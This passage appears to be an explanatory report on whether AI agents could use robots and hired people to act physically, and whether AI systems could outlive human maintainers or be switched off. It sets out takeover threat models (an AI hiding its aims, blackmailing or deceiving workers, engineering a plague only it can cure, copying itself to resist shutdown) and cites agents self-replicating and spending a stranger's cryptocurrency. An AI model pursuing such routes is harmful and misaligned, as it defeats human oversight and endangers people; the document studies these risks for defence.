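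In *Project Fetch: Phase two*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the programming tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 working almost alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt, approved commands and let the model move on to each new task. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, the team without Claude took 361 minutes, the team with Claude took 181 minutes, and Opus 4.7 took 9 minutes and 35 seconds on average.

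Claude still could not fetch the ball. It moved the robot dog behind the ball and knocked the ball roughly towards the start, but with too little control to bring it back. The tasks also did not require Claude to develop the low-level control that moves the dog's legs. The huge gain in speed was therefore in writing software and connecting to an unfamiliar machine. That matters to an agent trying to use a robot it has found, but it does not improve the robot's physical ability to handle objects.

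The other experiment tested only the planner. In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) put language models in charge of a small wheeled robot with no arms. To help deliver butter in an office, the robot had to find the packages by the door, work out which one held the butter, notice if the recipient had moved, and wait until they had taken the butter. Andon Labs, which ran the experiment, later opened the shop in San Francisco and the café in Stockholm.

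The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 40% of its trials. Three people who steered the same robot through a web page, without having seen the building or the tasks, averaged 95%. Each model tried each task only five times, so their ranking is not very reliable, but the gap between the models and the people is too large to be due to chance.

No model both noticed that the recipient had left and asked where they were. Grok 4 announced a delivery and left six seconds later, before anyone could have picked it up. Another model went to photograph some stairs as a warning and drove its robot off the edge. A human courier would notice the missing recipient or the stairs without being told to look, which is one benefit to an agent of hiring a person.

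Newer models did much better than these older ones in Anthropic and Andon Labs' later *Project Pilot*, which tested 15 models on flying a drone through an office to find and follow a particular person. The researchers split the job into five parts and compared each model with software people had written with the help of coding agents. Claude Fable 5 matched that software on four of the five parts in its best runs, and on three on average.

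The missing part was turning video of the office into an accurate map. On a real drone, Fable 5 followed its target more closely than the comparison software, but it could not get from room to room and flew at a wall it had mistaken for a doorway. If newer models can fix this, an agent may no longer have to pay someone to go and look at a place, as some RentAHuman customers do.

### Chores in other people's homes

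Figure's humanoids had the best 2026 result in unfamiliar homes, completing 56% of trials in 30 homes they had never entered, according to Salvador's *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026). The chores were tidying a living room, folding towels and making a bed. 凤凰网's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026) gives the count as 237 successes in 420 trials.

Figure ran the test itself, but under strict rules. According to 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, the robot had to finish the whole chore, such as putting away all 13 to 15 toys, and a trial failed if a person had to step in for safety. The homes and objects were new to the robot, but Figure had trained it on all three chores elsewhere. A household would also want more than one chore done, and at a 56% success rate for each, the robot would finish all three in about 18% of visits (0.56³) if the results were independent.

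By contrast, a general-purpose model can attempt almost any job but does many of them badly. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) tested language models' control of a simulated Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid, on ten tasks, after five practice runs at each. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. It succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor.

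Household work went far worse. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no laundry was in the washing machine at the end of any run. Soft cloth changes shape as the robot handles it, and the models had to learn each task from a handful of tries. Figure's robots could fold towels because they had learned from a huge number of recordings of people.

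### How soon robots could replace hired hands

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) makes the optimistic case that robot models are improving faster than before. Playground, a company that evaluates these models, compares them by their odds of outscoring an older model on the same benchmark. The leading model's odds rose more than ninefold in the three months to late November, after rising 2.4-fold over the previous year. However, about fivefold of that increase came from two models released eight days apart, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so it is weak evidence for a lasting trend.

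On the hardest tasks of a benchmark that uses real robots, the best language model finishes about one in ten. Counting failed attempts, each success takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in model fees, while a single attempt takes about three minutes and costs about $12. If the recent pace of improvement holds, Playground projects that nine in ten attempts will succeed within a year, which would bring the cost of a finished task to little more than that of a single attempt. At the slower pace of the past two years, the model would finish about a quarter of the tasks, at roughly $46 each.

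The sceptical argument is that the whole robot costs too much. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can already do three-quarters of physical job tasks in the United States, but mostly in limited settings. They are cheap enough to compete with people for only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%.

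최 (2026), in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*, estimates that robot prices have fallen by about 3% a year, so they would have to drop by about 70% over those 40 years (1 − 0.97^40). A 20% drop would raise the share of physical work that robots can do more cheaply than people from 0.3% to only 0.8%. Welding illustrates why the share stays low. A robot can weld, but automating the jobs around it, such as moving large parts, climbing ladders and checking quality, would cost about five times as much as a person.

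The two forecasts extend different trends. Playground's figures leave out the cost of buying, installing and repairing a robot, while Anthropic's estimate of 40 years assumes that mass production will not speed up the fall in robot prices. Tesla is betting that it will. *Physical AI*, an investor's analysis (Palihapitiya, 2026), reports that Tesla has begun early production on a line designed to build a million humanoids a year. At full speed, the line would match the whole industry's 2025 sales of full-size humanoids in less than three days, which implies that those sales were below about 8,200. The line's design capacity is little guide to how many robots it will make or who will buy them.

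The industry also has a poor record of predicting dates. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) collects decades of failed predictions, including a Wall Street analyst's claim in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away. In 2005 a South Korean minister expected a robot in every Korean household by 2020. These failures are a good reason to distrust any particular predicted year, but no robot at the time of those forecasts could walk into a stranger's home and finish a chore more than half the time.

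Robots will probably replace hired people first where the same work is repeated in one orderly place, such as a warehouse. One-off errands should take much longer. Unitree launched its G1 robot in 2024 at $16,000, which would pay for 640 jobs at the median price on RentAHuman in February. The robot would also have to be in the same city as the errand already.

The price of robots is less of a barrier when an agent, or whoever is using it, wants to avoid involving people. A business buys a robot when it is cheaper than a worker, but someone with a harmful plan might pay five times a worker's wage for a robot that won't question the task. The small share of jobs in which robots are competitive is therefore a better guide to employment than to how long harmful plans will require human helpers.

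### The people behind the robots

When a robot cannot complete a task, a person can take over its controls remotely, which is called teleoperation. The human volunteers in *Butter-Bench* worked this way. When the robot maker 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household humanoid in October 2025, it offered teleoperation as a service, with its staff guiding the robot through chores it had not learned. Teleoperation makes videos of robots hard to judge because a person off camera may be controlling the robot.

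A teleoperator is still a hired human worker, and often a well-informed one, because the robot's cameras show them the room. They can notice far more than a courier carrying a sealed box, and they can stop working. But they may live in another country, out of reach of the local police. In the laptop schemes, a person in America supplied the address while the skilled worker stayed abroad, but with a teleoperated robot there might be nobody at the address.

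Robots that work without an operator still depend on people for training data. Language models could learn from text already on the internet, but no comparable collection of data on physical skills exists. *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump In Robot Chore Success* (Koetsier, 2026) describes Figure's plan to spend a billion dollars in a year paying people to film themselves doing chores. Figure's *Project Go-Big* announced a partnership to collect such data with Brookfield, a company that owns more than 100,000 homes.

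华尔街见闻 reports that by September 2026 Figure was gathering about 35 minutes of recordings every second, as much as 2,100 people would produce by filming around the clock. A model trained with this data completed 56% of the trials in the 30 homes, compared with 9% for an otherwise identical model trained without it.

Depending on people to record training data gives society much less control than depending on people hired to do the task. A worker can refuse to deliver a parcel, but someone who films themselves opening drawers and packing bags has no chance to refuse if a robot uses those skills years later for a purpose they would have rejected. Companies will still need new recordings for new skills, but once a controller has learned a skill, every copy of the controller has that skill.

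### Who could stop a robot

A robot's suppliers can see more of how their products are used than most suppliers can. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026) announced a service that runs robot controllers on the company's own computers. Customers send in data from their robots and get movement commands back, so the company can see what a robot is doing in real time and cut it off. A company that rents out GPUs cannot see this. The provider of the language model that plans the robot's actions could also monitor requests and refuse them.

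This visibility may not last. Williams notes that a robot using Astra must stay connected, because Astra is far too large to run on board, but that robots will probably also need a small local model in case the connection fails. Physical Intelligence has already published two of its earlier controllers, which anyone can download and run at home without permission.

Few companies make capable humanoids, which should make it easier to check who buys them. Buyers of simpler machines would be harder to check. The robot arm that Astra used to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge sells for about $150, and drones are widely available.

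A body also brings back some limits that an agent otherwise escapes. A robot is in one place, where someone can find it, seize it or switch it off. During Project Fetch, the team with Claude told its robot dog to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. The organiser grabbed the dog and turned it off. Stopping a heavier machine in a locked building would be harder than stopping a robot dog in a room full of people.

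The models themselves are not yet a dependable safeguard. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested five recent Claude models in everyday situations designed to expose failures. The models nearly always behaved well when they only had to describe what they would do. When they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 runs. A model may be willing to refuse a dangerous request but fail to recognise one through a robot's camera.

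A maker that can reach its robots over the internet could disable all of them as soon as it learned of a danger, which nobody can do with hired people. But anyone who took over that connection would control the whole fleet. Short-range connections are also a risk. In 2025 security researchers disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth set-up of several Unitree robots, including the G1, that gave a nearby attacker full control and allowed an attack to spread from one robot to the next. The agents behind the break-ins of 2026 had already used stolen passwords to enter other companies' systems. An agent that entered a robot owner's systems in this way would not have to buy a robot or pass an identity check, and the maker would see only an existing customer using their robot.

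## Whether AI systems could keep running without people

Even an agent with a fleet of capable robots would run on computers that people power, repair and eventually replace. As long as AI systems depend on those people, an AI that needs to keep running has a strong reason not to kill them, and they can stop it by turning its computers off, if they are willing to.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

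In May 2025 the American research organisation RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains its method in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and they tried to disprove their hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They considered only whether an AI could cause human extinction, not whether it would try. They did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction, because some people would survive it.

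| Scenario | Main obstacle for the AI | RAND's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | The world's 12,000 or so warheads could not reach everyone | No plausible route to extinction |
| Engineered pandemic | Isolated communities would escape infection | Could not rule it out |
| Deliberate global heating | It would have to arrange the production of a few hundred megatons of powerful greenhouse gases without anyone stopping it | A true extinction threat, though AI's part in it is unclear |

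A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To cause extinction, the AI would therefore have to keep pursuing survivors after society had collapsed.

The team concluded that an AI could cause human extinction only if it had that aim, controlled the physical systems involved, could persuade people to help it and hide its actions, and could carry on without human maintainers. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's view that once enough people had died, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

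This reasoning fits the pandemic better than it fits global heating. The gases stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years, so they would go on heating the planet long after the AI had stopped. An AI that did not care whether it kept running might not need to survive without maintainers, and The Sociable does not list that ability among the minimum capabilities for this scenario. The AI would still need a lot of people or robots to make the gases.

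The study also offers little reassurance about disasters short of extinction, since an AI that needs people to maintain it might still kill many of them. The three people who did the study examined three kinds of threat and could easily have missed others. Vermeer himself finds it plausible that somebody will create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally.

### What the maintainers do

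Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, has proposed a milestone called self-sufficient AI. It would be reached when AI systems, along with their chips, power stations and robots, could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Cotra explains that the systems would have to repair and eventually replace the power grid and the buildings that house the chips just to stay switched on. To grow, they would also have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new data centres and power sources.

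Without people, the electricity would probably fail first. Grid operators have to match supply to demand continuously, and power stations that burn coal or gas need crews and fuel. Data centres have emergency diesel generators, but typically store enough fuel for a few days at most. Solar panels and dams could keep producing for longer, but they would help only a data centre that people had already set up to run on them alone.

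Chips wear out far more slowly. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, unexpected faults interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Meta traced 220 of the interruptions to faulty GPUs or their memory. If each of those meant a dead GPU, about 9% of the GPUs would fail in a year, and half of an unattended set would still work after seven years. This estimate is too optimistic, because one broken pump or network switch can stop many healthy GPUs at once. But the slow rate of GPU failure explains why a large data centre can run with a permanent staff of dozens or a few hundred, who mostly swap parts and look after the cooling and power equipment.

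Making replacement chips takes far more people. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, employs more than 80,000. It gets its most advanced chip-printing machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, which depends on thousands of suppliers. Much of what these workers know is not written down. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, by Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, discusses what would happen if everyone in the industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

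Nobody has counted how many people it takes to sustain today's AI systems. Cotra guesses tens of millions, and would like somebody to map the whole production chain and track how the number changes. The number matters because an AI could not easily coerce or win over a million people with specialised jobs, but it might find a thousand who were willing.

### An AI that borrows its hands

The opposing argument is that an AI does not need hands of its own, because it can get people to work for it through persuasion, payment or deception until robots are good enough. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an influential version in *Superintelligence* (2014). In his scenario, an AI improves itself until it far surpasses humans, hides its aims while it gathers resources, and acts openly only once nobody can stop it. Bostrom also recounts a story by Eliezer Yudkowsky in which the AI emails orders to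 laboratories and gets one person to combine the products, by payment, blackmail or deception. This produces tiny machines that can build better ones, after which the AI no longer needs human hands. Screening gene orders is partly a defence against this kind of plan.

Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, made the case to a general audience in 2025. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) gives their central claim: people will, by default, lose control of any superhuman AI they build. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that people would tend to die as a side effect of the AI using the world's resources for its own ends. This would not require the AI to hate anyone.

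The Spectator describes a response to people who hope to pull the plug on an AI. The AI could copy itself everywhere. It could also email a laboratory the instructions and payment for making a plague that only the AI could cure, which would give anyone who needed the cure a reason to keep it running. Some people would also "gleefully" give the AI the tools it needed.

The AI in these stories is much more capable than any that exists. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AIs of human ability could also defeat humanity, by growing to rival it in numbers and resources. In both cases, the argument has steps that evidence can support or undermine.

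| Step | Evidence for it so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The AI runs where its owner cannot stop it | Open-weight models have copied themselves across several servers | The servers were easy targets, and no closed model is known to have copied its weights out |
| It gets money | An agent paid fees from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet | Agents that tried to run honest businesses lost money |
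| It gets people to do what it needs | Agents have hired painters, baristas and shop staff | The work was harmless, and a company stood behind it |
| Nobody stops it in time | A warning about OpenAI's agents did not reach the right staff | OpenAI shut the agents down once it understood what was happening |
| The work produces machines that can replace the people | Robots can do some chores in unfamiliar homes | No robot can run a power station or a chip factory unaided |

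The first four steps have at least small precedents, but there is none for the fifth, which an AI would have to complete if it meant to outlive humanity.

All five steps also assume an AI that pursues long-term goals of its own. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* says Yudkowsky and Soares barely defend the premise that nobody can soon build an AI smarter than humans without giving it the power to develop such goals. A review in Lawfare adds that they do not settle whether a hostile AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

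### Leaks, slow experiments and self-defeat

A plan that needs many people is hard to keep secret. In 2016 the physicist David Robert Grimes used three exposed conspiracies to estimate that each person who knows a secret has about a four-in-a-million chance of giving it away each year. At that rate, a secret shared by a thousand people would have a 4% chance of exposure over ten years, but one shared by ten million would leak about 40 times a year. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that an AI could not secretly recruit everyone who keeps it running.

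An AI that relies on human workers may not have to hide most of what it does. Workers cannot leak a plan they do not know about, and much of the plan would look like ordinary business. Luna's staff know that an AI manages them, and a company whose AI ran a robot factory would probably advertise it. Bostrom's AI has to hide its aims, but many of its activities could be public. A person who notices something wrong needs a way to act on it, which the moderator of the German wiki largely lacked.

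Physical trial and error is also slow, however clever the AI. Six rounds of experiments with GPT-5 took six months, even in a laboratory that was already automated. Lee recalls visiting the robot company Starship six years earlier, when its small delivery robots seemed about to appear everywhere. They worked well and needed no major hardware breakthrough, but they are still not everywhere. He suspects that reliability, repairs and thin profits held them back.

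Cotra replies that companies have strong reasons to train AI on the skills that limit chip production, so much of the unwritten knowledge could be in the models before any crisis. A sufficiently capable AI could learn the rest as a human newcomer does, by reading and practising, badly at first. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies instead that an AI already in control would be in no hurry. That is true only if the AI can stay in control while it still relies on people who might turn against it.

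The objection most relevant to maintenance is that an AI would defeat itself by killing the workforce. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that murdering all humans in a society like today's would be "suicide" for an AI, because people run the power stations and make the replacement parts. Cotra agrees that an AI would bring itself down if it killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient.

AI systems' reliance on human workers is a good argument against a sudden massacre but a much weaker one against a takeover. Human rulers depend on farmers, soldiers and engineers without being under their control. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly hold power in the same way, while people kept doing the key physical work. The Existential Risk Observatory points out that whoever controls a society can order one part of the population to attack another, as many genocides have shown.

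Dependence on people also restrains an AI only if the AI recognises it. Claude Mythos 5 wrongly took its surroundings to be simulated. An AI that was as wrong about needing maintainers could do enormous harm before its power failed.

### From directed workers to robot factories

Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, has set out how the need for human workers might end. Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers, and the robots and factories can then build a full copy of themselves about once a year using present-day physical technology. In the third, microscopic machines might copy themselves within days or weeks. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses the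 same stages, the case for an economy that doubles every week, and the natural resources that could limit such growth.

The first stage does not require better robots. Rodriguez, introducing an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, describes a superintelligent AI coaching unskilled workers through construction tasks over their phones. Lee accepts that an AI could in theory run a whole society through people with cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could do everything at a reasonable cost. He hopes people would refuse to live like that.

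The tenfold estimate depends partly on how much better the best workers are than average ones. In the comments on Davidson and Hadshar's work, David Manheim objects that they assume too narrow a spread. If the best workers are many times better than average, good instructions could raise output even more than estimated. But the estimate could also be too high, since good welders and electricians rely partly on dexterity and practice, which nobody can pass on through an earpiece.

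In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) gets a similar growth rate for the second stage by another method. He uses US government tables for 2017 that show what each of 402 industries buys from the others. From these he calculates how fast a fully automated economy could grow if it put all its output into expanding. It would double roughly every year, or in well under two years once construction delays are included. If it reinvested half of its output, it would double every 20 months. If it gave up fossil fuels, the doubling time would be closer to two years.

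Binder assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. He expects such an AI to be able to operate robots too, and thinks robot bodies are already good enough. In his example, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock, replacing labour that costs $30 an hour, pays for itself in six weeks. Anthropic estimates that present robots are still too expensive for almost all physical work. Growth would also start slowly. Binder calculates that electricity generation would take about four years to double after AGI arrived, and another two to double again.

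He argues that even if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because everyone freed from the other tasks could move to that one. This is a good argument about growth, but an economy 20 times the size of today's would still depend on people and would stop if they refused to do the remaining task. Lee expects a similar division of work for a long time, with specialised machines doing 95 to 99% of a job and a person on site doing the rest, whether in a chip factory in Taiwan or at a mine in Chile.

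### How long the dependence might last

A simple calculation shows how much the doubling time matters. Suppose AI systems start with 20,000 capable robots and would need 20 million to maintain everything they run on, which is at the low end of Cotra's guess for how many people it would take. The number of robots would have to grow a thousandfold, which takes about ten doublings, because 2^10 is 1,024.

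The fast case below uses the one-year doubling time from Forethought and Binder. The slow case uses six years, about as long as the world's stock of factory robots took to double between 2017 and 2023.

| | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 1 year | 6 years |
| Time to reach 20 million robots | 10 years | 60 years |
| Time to reach 160 million, if the need is eight times greater | 13 years | 78 years |
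| Time from one-eighth of the target to all of it | 3 years | 18 years |

If the number of robots needed is eight times the estimate, reaching it takes only three more doublings, so the growth rate matters much more than the exact target. The count of doublings starts only when robots can do the work, which could take years. It also depends on robots lasting. If a robot's elbow wears out after a week, as in one of Lee's examples, factories might build only replacements, and the total would hardly grow.

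The two results are close to real forecasts. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He gives it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years and a 10 or 20% chance of never happening. The match doesn't confirm either forecast, because the starting number and the target are guesses.

The last row is the most worrying for oversight. In the fast case, people would still be doing seven-eighths of the work three years before the AI systems could do without them, so their position would look secure until shortly before they lost it. A government that started on a law then and took five years to pass it would be too late. In the slow case, it would have 18 years to act.

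An AI also would not have to build all the robots itself. According to another RAND paper, millions of robots could one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. People and companies would have bought them for ordinary jobs, such as cleaning and warehouse work.

### Whether people could switch the systems off

As long as people run the power stations, they can in principle turn AI off. But powerful AI systems run across many computers, so no single switch can shut them down, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Companies are therefore testing layered defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and shut down the resources they use. This can work when one company owns everything involved, as OpenAI did when it stopped its tests in July.

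*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes that if dangerous AI systems already exist, restrictions on training new ones become less relevant, and governments have to focus on controlling the computers that run the existing ones.

In the extreme case, an AI has already spread around the world and is about to cause a catastrophe. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three responses that the United States might carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect.

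The most drastic option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Covering the world would probably take hundreds of detonations, and nobody can predict how well they would work, partly because ordinary buildings provide some shielding. The pulses could cripple the power grids and communications that people would need to fight the AI. Other nuclear states might also mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate.

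Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the AI to spread and coordinate, but a complete shutdown is unlikely to succeed because the network has so many alternative routes in so many countries. The attempt would also disrupt essential services everywhere. Vermeer's third option is to release specialised AI programs to hunt or hinder the rogue one. This would be more precise, but it is speculative, and people could lose control of those programs too.

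Vermeer concludes that none of these tools is likely to be reliable, that countries should plan together before a crisis, and that preventing one matters most. His pessimism applies to measures of last resort. He deliberately leaves out local steps, such as cutting power to data centres or separating networks, which he expects to be critical to any wider strategy. These are the steps that the people who maintain AI systems could take, and they would work best early on, when an AI runs in only a few places.

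Somebody would also have to know which data centre to turn off. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to find out who was responsible. If they had wrongly blamed a foreign government, they could have started a conflict while the agents kept running. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) recommends that governments build the ability to halt dangerous AI activities before they need it.

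### Why reliance makes refusal costly

Even a working off switch is useful only if people are willing to accept the harm from using it. A simple rule would be to shut a system down when the expected harm from leaving it on exceeds the harm from turning it off. If a catastrophe would do *L* of damage and a shutdown would do *C*, this means acting when the probability of catastrophe is above *C*/*L*. If the catastrophe would be 1,000 times as damaging as the shutdown, a 0.1% chance would justify acting. If society came to rely on the system so heavily that a shutdown would do 50 times as much damage, the threshold would rise to 5%. The first signs of trouble may never justify an estimate that high.

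*Un-unpluggability*, an essay on how people might become unable to turn AI off, predicts that economic and emotional dependence will eventually make shutdown unthinkable, even if everyone said they believed there was a 1% chance that the systems would be used to cause human extinction. This may be too pessimistic, since governments closed schools, offices and borders at huge cost in 2020 because of a new virus. But people were already dying by then, whereas the evidence for shutting down an AI might be only a few strange log entries.

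In his Scientific American article, Vermeer also argues against a general shutdown of AI as a precaution, because people care a great deal about the benefits and should not give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. That is reasonable while the evidence of danger is weak, but the benefits will probably keep growing, so his argument will become harder to resist even if the evidence gets stronger.

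Competition also makes a shutdown more damaging for whoever orders it. Binder argues that if one US state banned the robots, the factories would move to the next, and that a country that gave them up would fall behind one that did not. Similarly, a government that switched them off alone would bear all the losses, while AI systems elsewhere kept running and could still cause the catastrophe.

Attempts to make AI more dependable can have a similar effect. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) points out that AI systems already support many US services, and wants the government to designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure to protect it from attack. This is a sensible defense against hackers trying to take the systems offline, but backup sites and spare power supplies could also make a dangerous system harder for the authorities to stop.

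Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues for a different kind of resilience, society's ability to withstand disruption from AI. A hospital that keeps paper procedures and staff who know how to use them can lose its AI system for a week without patients dying as a result. A bank that can switch to another company's model does not need the authorities to leave its current one running. These precautions cost money even when nothing goes wrong, and a business that has replaced its staff with AI to save money has little reason to keep paying for them unless a regulator requires it.
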